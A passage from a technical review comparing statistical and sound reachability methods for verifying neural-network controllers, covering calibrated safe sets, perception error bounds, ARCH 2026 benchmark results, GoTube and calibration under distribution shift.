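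The main example has three cars, each described by two position coordinates and a heading, for nine state variables. The cars move at constant speed, and the controller steers them to avoid collisions. With about 3.7 million simulated starts and no failures allowed, the certified safe set fills 56% of the state space, and at least 99.999% of it is safe. Allowing 731 failures enlarges the set to 81% of the state space but lowers the minimum safe share to 99.974%. The set becomes 45% larger, while the bound on the share of unsafe starts rises 26-fold.

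### Retraining on simulated outcomes

Lin and Bansal also improve the safe set by retraining the network. They simulate the learned controller from many starting states, record how close each run comes to the unsafe set, and train the network to predict these distances. The controller stays the same, but the network predicts more accurately which starting states the controller keeps safe. Underestimating safety is less dangerous than overestimating it, so they weight underestimates only a thousandth as much as overestimates in training.

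The simulations test the method on the three cars and on a rocket with six state variables that has to reach a landing zone. In the hardest problem, the rocket also has to avoid two forbidden zones, a tall one to the left of the landing zone and the airspace below it. All the sets described below are at least 99.99% safe with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

| Problem | Safe share of state space before retraining | After retraining |
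|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with forbidden zones | 0% | 19% |

In the ordinary landing problem, many of the recovered starts lead the rocket out through the bottom of DeepReach's training region. The learned values there were too low, but their gradient still pointed the controller in the right direction. In the problem with forbidden zones, the original network ranked safe and unsafe starts so poorly that no required value gave a 99.99% safe set. The retrained network recovered a useful set with the same controller, so the failure was more in the value function's labels than in the control.

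Lin and Bansal's two papers simulate dynamics without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The extension is difficult because each test run would need the worst disturbance for its initial state. DeepReach can supply a learned adversary to generate these disturbances, but if they fall well short of the worst case, unsafe initial states will pass the test.

### Misses that are collisions

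A trajectory may leave a calibrated flowpipe by only a millimeter and remain far from any obstacle. In the three-car problem, however, every start wrongly labeled safe leads to a collision between two cars under the learned controller, and a 99.99% safe set may contain one such start in 10,000.

The starts that lead to collisions need not be spread evenly across the certified set. Retraining changed the three-car safe set most where the third car starts between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suggest that safety is harder to model there. If such starts made up a thousandth of the certified set and included all the permitted failures, one in ten of them would end in a collision. If cars often started in this arrangement, the collision rate would then be far above the certified 0.01%.

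## Studies that combine statistical bounds with sound reachability

Surrogate flowpipe methods treat the whole control loop as unknown, but engineers often know most of it. For example, a drone maker may have accurate equations of motion and all of the neural controller's weights, but no formula for the camera image at a given position. Several studies therefore use data only for the unknown part and analyze the rest with a sound reachability tool.

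The engineer first calibrates a bound on an unknown quantity, such as the error of a position estimate, so that it holds over a whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε. The sound reachability tool then assumes the bound holds and computes sets that contain every trajectory whose errors stay within it. A trajectory can leave these sets only if one of its errors exceeds the bound, so the probability of leaving is at most ε.

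The sound reachability analysis adds nothing to ε, however many steps it covers. If there are two unknown quantities, the engineer divides ε between them. For example, allowing a 3% chance of error for the position estimate and 2% for gusts gives a total of at most 5%, even if the two are related. The final claim depends on both the calibration distribution and the plant equations, and ε does not include the risk that either is wrong.

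### Perception errors that depend on the state

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, apply this design to loops in which a neural network estimates the state from images. They write the estimate as

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ

where g(xₖ) is the quantity the network should report and vₖ is its error. The controller receives only yₖ, so the reachability tool needs a bound on vₖ but no model of the camera.

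Waite and colleagues use the example of the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel image, and the controller receives the true velocity. They blurred the images, which made the errors much larger on some parts of the track than on others. A single constant bound has to be wide enough for the largest errors everywhere on the track. Cleaveland and colleagues use a separate bound for each time step, which is better, but cars reach the parts with large errors at different times, so the bound has to be wide at all of those times.

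Waite and colleagues instead divide the track into M regions and give each its own bound. A calibration trajectory's score for a region is its largest error while the car is there. Each region's bound is the conformal threshold for a miss probability of ε/M, so the total miss probability is at most ε by a union bound. With ε = 0.05, seven regions require at least 139 calibration trajectories. Dividing ε among the 90 time steps would require 1,799.

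A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It starts with many random sets of boundaries, keeps the better ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. The algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of the bounds at all the states in the data. Regions that the car visits more often get more weight. Early steps also get more weight, because an early error has more time to grow. Of 2,000 calibration trajectories, 500 determine the regions and the other 1,500 set the bounds.

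The sound tool, Verisig, then computed reachable sets with 95% coverage:

| Perception bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two optimized regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Three optimized regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimized regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

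The track is 1.8 units long, so the constant bound leaves the car's position almost undetermined at some point. Seven optimized regions reduce the widest set by a factor of eight. Boundary placement matters as much as the number of boundaries, since five equal regions gave a width of 0.520 and four gave 0.230.

The advantage over time-based bounds is less certain than it appears in the table. Waite and colleagues used 100 trajectories to choose the weights for the time-based bounds. A longer follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), used up to 200, and the widest time-based set shrank to 0.177. Seven regions still did better, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

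The guarantee is only marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration datasets and starting positions. If every trajectory visits all seven regions, each bound is the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the particular bounds obtained would have to use the fourth-largest. The sound reachability analysis covers every start in the initial set, but the perception errors may exceed their bounds much more often from some starts than from others.

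### A racing car and the cost of branching

The follow-up study also allows the error budget to be split unevenly, so a region where a small increase in risk greatly reduces the bound can receive a larger share. This made little difference for the mountain car. With six regions, the total width of the reachable sets over all steps fell from 4.93 to 4.84.

The second test uses a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner guided by 21 laser range readings. A neural network and a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions at once, estimate how far the car has strayed from a reference path. The controller then steers 15 degrees left or right. Geng and colleagues divide the floor into rectangles because most of the large perception errors occur near the corner.

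Here the gain over time-based bounds was small. With nine regions, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 square meters, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. The verified distance to the nearest wall was 20.95 centimeters, compared with 19.99. This may be partly because the regional bounds were conservative, since 97.5% of the test runs stayed within them although the target was 95%. Geng and colleagues attribute this conservatism to the union bound and suggest optimizing weights across regions, which could replace the union bound with a single score. For each region, their procedure also ranks only the trajectories that visit it. Giving the others a score of zero would be equally valid and could tighten the bounds.

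With state-dependent bounds, if a reachable set straddles two regions, the sound tool has to follow each part separately, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The racing car's controller adds branches whenever the set allows steering in either direction. Geng and colleagues therefore group branches whose centers are close together and enclose each group in one larger set. The result remains sound because the larger set contains every branch in the group.

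Merging too many branches makes the sets loose. With a limit of 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours and established that the car stays at least 9 centimeters from the wall. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the verified distance to 20.95 centimeters. A limit of 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the distance further, because the car passes closest to the wall before the branches become numerous.

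These results combine a probabilistic guarantee for perception with a proof for motion. The miss probability does not grow with time because each score covers the whole run. The sets can still grow, and the guarantee ends after 90 steps for the mountain car and 50 for the racing car. It also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration data, since another controller would visit different states. For the racing car, the proof depends on motion equations that ignore tire slip.

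### Calibrated intervals for unknown dynamics

Ma and colleagues address systems whose equations of motion are also unknown by learning a network that predicts the next state from the current state and control input. They apply this network and the controller repeatedly from a known state to predict K steps. They then use calibration trajectories to measure how far the true state deviates from the prediction at each step, including errors accumulated from earlier predictions. The resulting intervals form a tube around each predicted path, and a starting state passes the check if its tube contains no unsafe state.

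The check applies to one start at a time, so Ma and colleagues repeat it for N random starts. If v of them pass, their theorem gives

P(safe for K steps) ≥ ( v/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) (1 − ε)(1 − δ)

The square-root term allows for sampling error in the share of starts that pass, and ε is the probability that a trajectory leaves its tube. With the study's values of N = 2,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound cannot exceed 82.9%, even if every start passes.

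The theorem assumes that the tube has 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. A run can become unsafe only if its start fails the check or the run leaves its tube, so adding the risks of these two events gives a bound without that assumption. This correction lowers the bound only from 82.9% to 82.6% if every start passes, but from 40% to 35% if half of them pass.

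Direct testing would give a stronger guarantee for the finished controller. If 2,000 runs of the true system all stayed safe, the holdout method would establish a safety probability of at least 99.85% with 95% confidence. The reachability calculation can also guide training. Unlike a count of collisions, the distance between a predicted tube and an unsafe state changes smoothly with the controller's weights, so the training algorithm can use it to determine how to adjust them.

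Ma and colleagues train the controller jointly for high reward, narrow intervals and a large distance between the tube and the unsafe states. During training, a second network predicts the width of the intervals, because sorting calibration scores does not give a useful gradient. This network's training loss gives more weight to errors in variables that affect the safety limits. Its predictions have no coverage guarantee, so the final check uses ordinary conformal thresholds. Training starts with a short horizon, which grows by one step when the controller passes the safety check or after a fixed number of rounds.

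They compared the trained controllers with five other methods for safe reinforcement learning in seven simulated settings:

| Setting | Variables | Safety requirement | Verified safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Pole within 0.2 radians of upright, cart within 2.4 m of center | At least 50 steps, other methods at most 20 |
| Lane following | 3 | Within 0.7 m of the lane's center and 45° of its direction | Better than the other methods |
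| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Limited tilt and area, no contact with obstacles | Two other methods also reach long horizons |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | Limited tilt and area, no contact with obstacles | Two other methods also reach long horizons |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | At least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle | One other method does as well |
| Car driving to a goal | 72 observed | No contact with hazards or fragile objects | Better than the other methods |
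| Running robot | 17 observed | Speed limit | Better than the other methods |

The 50 steps for the pole last 2.5 seconds. On the quadrotors, the competing methods that matched the verified horizons did so by learning to stay almost in place, which is safe but does not reach the goal. On the running robot, two competing methods earned higher rewards but had weaker safety guarantees.

The final claim is probabilistic throughout, because even the share of starting states that pass is an estimate. The claim usually weakens over a longer horizon because the tubes widen and fewer starting states pass. If the analyst splits ε = 0.1 equally over the steps, 1,000 calibration trajectories give no finite interval beyond 100 steps. Ma and colleagues compared this split with a single score per trajectory. The two gave nearly the same verified safety in most settings, but the split did better on the planar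 quadrotor.

### Probabilities computed without sampling error

A sound tool can also compute bounds on a probability if the engineer knows the distribution of the inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural network with Gaussian inputs. The method divides the input space into boxes and classifies each one using CROWN, a tool that bounds a network's outputs over a box. A box is safe if the bounds show that all its outputs are safe, unsafe if they show that all its outputs are unsafe, and otherwise undecided.

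For independent Gaussian inputs, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which standard functions give directly. The probability of a safe output then lies between

L = Σ P(safe boxes) and U = 1 − Σ P(unsafe boxes)

The gap between L and U is the total probability of the undecided boxes. To reduce it, the algorithm repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box. Random samples show roughly where safe outputs turn into unsafe ones, and a regression tree places the cuts near that boundary. The bounds remain correct even if the sample is poor, although the calculation may be slower or the gap wider.

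Li and colleagues tested nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs. The requirement was that the network should not report "clear of conflict". For one network, their tool took 47 seconds to bound the probability of safety between 98.5% and 100%. ProbStar, an earlier sound tool, took 316 seconds and gave a range from 93.4% to 99.7%. Across the nine networks, the gap between the new tool's lower and upper bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, narrower than ProbStar's in every case, but ProbStar had the lower upper bound for eight of the nine. Since both tools are sound, an engineer can use the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds, which for the first network gives a range from 98.5% to 99.7%.

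The method becomes much less precise with more inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points in four tests. A 65-point gap is little help in judging whether the controller is acceptable.

Ordinary sampling can produce an equally narrow range with little computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 32,000 random inputs are enough to match the first network's 1.5-point gap with 95% confidence. Reducing the risk of error to one in a billion takes about 183,000 inputs, which is still a modest number for such a small network. Eliminating sampling error is therefore a weak reason to prefer the sound calculation in this case.

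A better reason is that the classification of the boxes does not depend on the input distribution. If the inputs turn out to have a different mean or spread, the same boxes remain safe or unsafe, and only their probabilities need recalculating. The new range may be wider if the undecided boxes have become more probable. The engineer would have to reweight or replace samples from the old distribution.

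The result is sound but covers only one evaluation of the network. In a control loop, the distribution of the next input depends on all earlier outputs and rarely remains Gaussian. Even if an engineer could establish the same 98.5% lower bound at each of 50 steps, the union bound would guarantee only 24% for the whole run, and nothing after 66 steps. The backward calculation by Katz and colleagues avoids part of this loss.

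### Simulation before proof

Random simulation can keep a sound tool from trying to prove a false specification. In the 2026 competition, CORA first simulates random runs of each benchmark. If one violates the specification, CORA computes a sound enclosure of that run to rule out numerical error as the cause of the apparent violation. If none does, it attempts a proof for the whole initial set. CROWN-Reach also includes a sampling-based search, and JuliaReach encloses a run from a chosen starting point.

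Showing a violation can be much faster than proving safety, because it requires finding only one bad run rather than enclosing all runs. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two controllers of the double pendulum, one of which violates its specification. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to show the violation and almost 14 minutes to prove the other controller safe. CROWN-Reach took 1.2 and 67 seconds, respectively. The two specifications differ slightly, so the comparison is not exact.

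This combination gives a fully sound guarantee, so there is no failure probability to accumulate over the time horizon. Sampling affects only how quickly the tool finds an answer.

On the spacecraft-docking problem, CORA and JuliaReach found neither a violation nor a proof for the full initial set, but JuliaReach could prove safety with the range of each of the two starting velocities halved. This smaller set has a quarter of the original volume. If the starting states are uniformly distributed, an engineer could combine that proof with random tests of the other three-quarters. If 59 such tests were all safe, the failure probability in that region would be at most 5%, and the overall failure probability at most 3.75%, both with 95% confidence. The competition does not require such partial claims.

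### Bounds on how nearby trajectories separate

One simulation can represent many starting states if the engineer knows how far neighboring trajectories can move apart. A discrepancy function β(x, x′, t) bounds the distance at time t between trajectories that start at x and x′. A verification tool covers the initial set with small balls, simulates one trajectory from the center of each, and surrounds that trajectory with a tube whose radius comes from β. If a tube overlaps the unsafe set, the tool tries again with smaller balls.

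The result is sound if the discrepancy function is correct. The general Lipschitz bound ‖x − x′‖ e^(Lt) is a valid choice, but *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) points out that it becomes too loose even for moderate L. For L = 2 per second and a horizon of five seconds, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so a tube with a final radius of 10 centimeters requires an initial ball with a radius of about 5 micrometers. Tools such as C2E2 therefore use the plant's equations to find tighter discrepancy functions.

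*DRYVR* (2017) describes a tool that learns the discrepancy function β from simulations, for systems whose equations are unavailable. If β is exponential, this is a two-dimensional problem. Each pair of trajectories gives a series of points, with time on one axis and the logarithm of the relative separation on the other. A straight line above all the points gives the parameters of β.

In experiments on automotive models, 10 to 20 simulated trajectories were usually enough to learn a discrepancy function. The developers then checked the function on every pair among 1,000 new trajectories at every recorded time. Functions learned from more than 10 trajectories were correct at 96% of these points, and those learned from more than 20 were correct at over 99.9%.

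These percentages count time points, so they don't show how many whole trajectories satisfied the bound. If 0.1% of the points are wrong and each trajectory has 100 points, the bound could fail somewhere for as many as 10% of the trajectory pairs. The reachability proof requires the bound to hold at all times and for all initial states in each ball. DryVR's result is therefore sound only if the learned function is correct, and the test percentages don't give the probability that it is.

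An engineer could obtain a statistical bound for a single ball by simulating 59 random starts in it and checking whether each trajectory stays inside the tube up to the horizon. If all 59 do, the tube contains at least 95% of trajectories from that ball with 95% confidence. Dividing δ among 1,000 balls raises the number of simulations to 194 per ball.

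## Benchmark comparisons of size, accuracy and running time

A statistical guarantee is easiest to justify where no sound tool can produce a proof in reasonable time. The results of the 2026 ARCH competition are a good guide to where that happens. Sasaki and colleagues report them for four sound tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. The plants have at most 12 state variables, and the controllers are small, with at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons.

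### What sound tools can prove in 2026

The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof:

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | unknown |
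| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, analyzes loops with continuous feedback, so its times are not comparable.

No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA proves the quadrotor's specification about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which divides the initial set into 1,024 boxes and analyzes each one. On the double pendulum, however, CROWN-Reach finds a proof and CORA does not.

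Network size poorly predicts how hard the proof is. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot and have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA takes 180 times longer for the standard controller than for the robust one, although simulating either would take the same time.

CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proves the specification only after each starting range is cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the starting set's volume. For spacecraft docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with distance and is nonlinear in the state variables. Something else probably contributes too, because CORA's enclosure grows explosively whatever the specification is.

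The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### The same benchmarks in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested a newer sound tool, CLIPPER, on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. CLIPPER represents the plant and the network over all time steps as one graph and bounds each nonlinear part by linear functions. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits either the range of a state variable at some time step or the input range of a neuron, then repeats the analysis on each part.

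CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold in discrete time, and CORA proved five. None of the six tools in the study could prove the quadrotor or docking specification. CORA proved the quadrotor specification in 33 seconds in the competition, but for different equations of motion. The discrete version uses forward Euler steps, which assume that the velocity stays constant during each step.

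Approximating continuous dynamics with Euler steps can reverse a verification result. The TORA benchmark is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. All four competition tools proved that two of its controllers reach their goal in continuous time, but in discrete time both controllers miss it. Without the weight's influence, the cart would oscillate with constant amplitude. Each half-second Euler step multiplies that amplitude by √1.25, so after ten steps it is about three times the correct value.

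The study also shows how much a tool's settings affect the trade-off between running time and tightness. On the unicycle benchmark, replacing CLIPPER's usual linear bounds with tighter ones reduced the volume of the reachable set by a factor of 3.3 but increased the running time sevenfold.

### Calibrated sets against matrix zonotopes

Huang and colleagues compare a statistical method with a sound one on the same data. The system is linear, with five state variables, random inputs and no neural controller, and the horizon is five steps.

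The sound method needs a bound on the noise but not the system's equations. From the recorded trajectories and this bound, it computes a matrix zonotope, a set of matrices that contains every linear model consistent with the data. At each step, it multiplies the current set of states by this whole set of models. The statistical method fits a single model by least squares and adds a calibrated error margin, and it does not need the noise bound. Both methods used the same 200 trajectories, which the statistical method split equally between training and calibration.

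| | Noise with equal components | Noise with independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each component | ±0.005 | ±0.0173 |
| Volume of sound sets relative to calibrated sets | 2.6 times | 47 million times |
| The same ratio per dimension | 1.2 times | 34 times |

The ratios are averages over 20 data sets, and the last row is the fifth root of the volume ratio.

The ratio is huge because the uncertainty about the model multiplies the set of states, so a larger set adds more uncertainty at the next step and grows even larger. With independent noise components, the volume of the sound set grew by a factor of 3.1 million between the first and fifth steps, and that of the calibrated set by a factor of 2.2. The volume grows much less if all noise components are equal, because the uncertainty about the model then pushes the state in only one direction at each step. Increasing the number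 of trajectories from 30 to 200 reduced the final volume of the sound sets by only 1.3% for equal components and 16% for independent ones.

The sound sets are guaranteed to contain every trajectory that the noise bound allows, whereas the calibrated sets are guaranteed to contain at least 95% of trajectories, with 95% confidence. For the noise with equal components, both kinds of set contained all 10,000 test trajectories, so the calibrated sets exceeded their guaranteed coverage in this test.

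The comparison is also of little use for judging tools such as CORA, which start from known equations. Most of the factor of 47 million comes from having to allow for every model that fits the data, which is unnecessary when the equations are known.

Choices within the statistical method also affect the size of the set. Calibrating the error of each step separately, instead of the error accumulated from the start, made the final set 11 times larger. Requiring the guarantee to hold for the particular calibration set, rather than on average, increased the volume by 27% with 100 calibration trajectories but by only 3% with 5,000.

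### GoTube's sampled tubes

The best-known direct comparison that includes neural controllers is older. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, enclose all trajectories that start in a small ball. The system must be deterministic, with known differential equations. For each time t, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw starting points at random from the surface of the initial ball, and simulate them and the ball's center up to time t.
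2. Find m, the greatest distance between a sampled trajectory and the center's trajectory.
3. Around each starting point, find a cap of neighboring points whose trajectories should end within μm of the center's trajectory, where μ is slightly above 1.
4. Add samples until the caps cover enough of the surface for the desired confidence.
5. Use a ball of radius μm as the reachable set at time t.

Sampling the surface is enough because the flow maps the boundary of the initial ball to the boundary of the reachable set. The radius r of a cap follows from

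λr + Δr² = μm − d

where d is the distance that the sampled trajectory ends from the center's, λ is the factor by which the flow stretches small distances near that sample, and Δ limits how quickly λ changes between starting points. The left side bounds how much farther out a neighbor at distance r can end up.

Because each ball comes from new simulations rather than from the previous ball, errors do not accumulate as they do in sound tools. Gruenbacher and colleagues compared the average volume of the balls with the results of four sound tools, using μ = 1.1 and 99% confidence:

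| System | Best sound tool | GoTube |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Robot arm | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Cardiac cell | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CartPole, first neural controller, 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ |
| CartPole, second neural controller, 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |

The results were mixed on the classical systems, but GoTube's tubes were far smaller on the neural ones. Three of the four sound tools failed on both controllers. The fourth also failed when Gruenbacher and colleagues extended the horizon to ten seconds, while GoTube still produced a tube.

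GoTube's 99% is the confidence that the ball at one time step is large enough for all the starting points considered. Unlike coverage, it does not allow a share of them to be missed. But the theorem covers only one time step and a finite number of starting points, and 99% at each step does not give 99% for the whole tube. The limit Δ is also estimated statistically from the samples, whereas a sound tool would have to prove such a limit for the entire ball.

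The comparison is now out of date for sound tools. It included LRT-NG, Flow*, CAPD and LRT, none of which took part in the 2026 competition under its own name. However, CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for the plant and adds a much stronger analysis of the network. CORA's CartPole proof also covers ten seconds, but its controller and initial set differ from GoTube's, so it does not show which tool would now do better. The conformal statistical methods that appeared from 2023 onward are not designed to cover every starting point, but they can handle random noise, for which GoTube is not yet suitable.

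### Large networks outside a control loop

The strongest evidence that statistical methods can handle large networks comes from image segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. NNV, the star-set tool that Hashemi and colleagues use for surrogate flowpipes, now has a probabilistic mode for such networks. *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of VeriVITAL's documentation for NNV, cites the 2025 conference paper *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* as the source of the method.

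The method randomly perturbs one image, for instance by darkening some of its pixels, and runs the network on thousands of such variants. It then calibrates a set that should contain the network's outputs for a new variant. A pixel counts as robust if its original class scores highest everywhere in that set.

A plain box around millions of outputs is very loose. The version in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* therefore reduces the outputs to their main directions of variation and takes the convex hull of the training outputs there. Its surrogate is the original network followed by a projection onto this hull, so the surrogate's outputs lie in the hull by construction. Calibration only has to cover the distance between the network's real output and the projected one. Each of these results has 99.7% confidence:

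| Network and images | Parameters | Outputs | Calibration runs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| UNet, eye scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

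The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 parameters, so the largest of these networks is about 7,000 times as large. It took the least time because its coverage target was lower and it used the plain box.

None of these networks controls anything in the tests. Each certificate covers one image and one way of perturbing it, and VeriVITAL lists recalibration for every test point as the main computational burden. Ten seconds of driving at ten images per second would produce 100 images, and certifying them with BiSeNet would take about 30 hours. If the miss probability is 0.1% per image, the chance of at least one miss during the drive could be as high as 10%. The certificates also would not show where the car goes, since that depends on how a controller uses the segmented images.

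### What a fair comparison needs

No published study appears to have run sound and statistical methods side by side on the ARCH benchmarks. Existing comparisons use systems that the statistical method's developers chose, such as the quadcopter on which Nath and colleagues ran a sound tool.

A fair comparison would use the same system and the same treatment of time, since the pendulum and TORA verdicts both depend on that treatment. It would also use the same horizon, since GoTube and LRT-NG both produced tubes for CartPole over one second, but only GoTube did over ten. The uncertainty has to match as well, so researchers have to state which distribution over the sound tool's starting box they used for the statistical method.

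Reported running times should include the same work for surrogate methods and sound tools. Surrogate methods compute a flowpipe in seconds or minutes, but training can take hours. Sound tools also need setup work that running times leave out. For example, the CORA team tuned its settings for every competition benchmark. A comparison of volumes should also give the ratio per dimension, because a set that is twice as wide in each direction has 32 times the volume in five dimensions and 4,096 times in twelve.

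Above all, each time should stand next to the claim it pays for. The quadrotor shows why. Suppose one simulated flight takes 0.01 seconds on a single core, and the analyst draws starting states uniformly from the box. CORA's proof implies that an accurate simulation would find no failures, so the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Time | Claim about the quadrotor's specification |
|---|---|---|
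| CORA | 33 s | Holds from every start in the box |
| CROWN-Reach | 3,466 s | Holds from every start in the box |
| 59 random flights | 0.6 s | Fails from at most 5% of starts, with 95% confidence |
| 3,300 random flights | 33 s | Fails from at most 0.09% of starts, with 95% confidence |
| 346,600 random flights | 3,466 s | Fails from at most 0.0009% of starts, with 95% confidence |

Given the third column, an engineer who trusts the equations has little reason to prefer any of the simulations to CORA's proof. Without that column, the 59 flights would look like the best method. Using all 64 cores would allow more flights but would not change the kind of claim they support.

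No competition tool has a proof for the full initial set of the docking benchmark, and CORA's unsuccessful attempt took 95 seconds. Three thousand random runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%. This bound is weaker than a proof but more informative than the competition's current result of "unknown".

### Which costs grow with the problem

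Simulation scales well to large problems. Each control cycle needs one pass through the network, so running time grows roughly in proportion to the network's size and the number of cycles, and many runs can proceed in parallel. Calibration with a single score per trajectory scales equally well. In Huang and colleagues' linear example, the same 100 calibration trajectories were enough when the horizon grew from five steps to 50, and fitting, calibration and propagation together took 0.05 seconds.

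Training is harder to scale, because a surrogate has to predict more variables over more steps, and a poor surrogate needs a wide margin. The bounds can also loosen quickly, even when the computation finishes. GoTube's running time grows only linearly with the horizon, but for the first CartPole controller, the average volume of its 95%-confidence tube rose from 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ over one second to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ over ten. Gruenbacher and colleagues did not test whether the longer tube was small enough to prove that the pole stays up.

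Geometric accuracy scales worst, as the lower bounds on sample size imply. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation GoTube requires grows exponentially with the state dimension. The surface of an n-dimensional ball has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it with caps a tenth as wide as the ball takes on the order of 10ⁿ⁻¹ caps. A pendulum with two state variables needs about ten caps, and a system with twelve needs about 100 billion.

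## Experiments in which the deployed system differs from the calibration data

Most of the coverage figures so far come from tests on the same simulated distribution that produced the calibration data. *pacSTL* (2025) is a typical example. It checks quadrotor and ship specifications against sampled reachable sets, with no distribution shift between computing the sets and using them. In deployment, the distribution usually differs from the one used for calibration. An engineer may retrain the controller, the aircraft may take off from states that are rare in the data, or the simulator may omit some feature of the real machine.

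### How a control loop changes its own data

In a control loop, the controller's actions determine which states appear in the data. If an engineer uses a reachable set to redesign the controller, the new controller produces different trajectories, and the set's guarantee no longer applies to them.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates this effect with a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignores this reaction. A calibrated tube around the predicted path should contain the pedestrian's real path for 50 steps with probability 90%, and the car plans a route that avoids the tube. A smaller tube lets the car drive closer, so the pedestrian swerves further and a larger tube is needed.

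In each of many episodes, the car drove the same plan 1,000 times before the tube and the plan were updated. When each new radius was set to the latest calibration threshold q, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. Coverage also fell to almost zero under two rules that never recalibrated.

The remedy is a bound κ on how far the pedestrian's path can move when the tube's radius changes by one unit. The new radius must then be at least q + κ|r_new − r_old|. For a shrinking tube, the smallest radius that meets this condition is

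r_new = (q + κ·r_old) / (1 + κ)

With this kind of margin, coverage stayed at its target while the radius settled near 0.78.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its tubes started with a radius of 8 meters, and the first threshold was 1.31 meters. With κ = 0.6, the rule gives a radius of (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or 3.82 meters, and after five updates the radius was about 1 meter. Coverage did not collapse even without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained alongside drones that avoid collisions, so they hardly reacted to the changes. The size of the shift therefore depends on how strongly the surroundings respond. For real pedestrians, an engineer would have to estimate κ, and too low an estimate would invalidate the guarantee.

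### Calibrating the prediction error

Huang and colleagues instead look for a score that barely depends on the controller. Their algorithm, Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability (CDDR), works as follows:

1. Fit a linear model to the training trajectories by least squares.
2. For each calibration trajectory, start the model at the recorded initial state, apply the recorded inputs, and predict the states x̂(k) at all steps.
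3. Divide each component of the prediction error e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) by its standard deviation in the training data. The trajectory's score is the largest absolute value over all components and steps.
4. Choose a threshold q̂ that gives training-conditional coverage.
5. Propagate the initial set and the full range of permitted inputs through the model. At each step, add a box whose half-widths are q̂ times the standard deviations.

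Step 2 makes the method robust. The prediction uses the inputs that the controller actually applied, so if a new controller steers somewhere else, the prediction follows. For a linear plant with matrix A and noise w, the error at step k is

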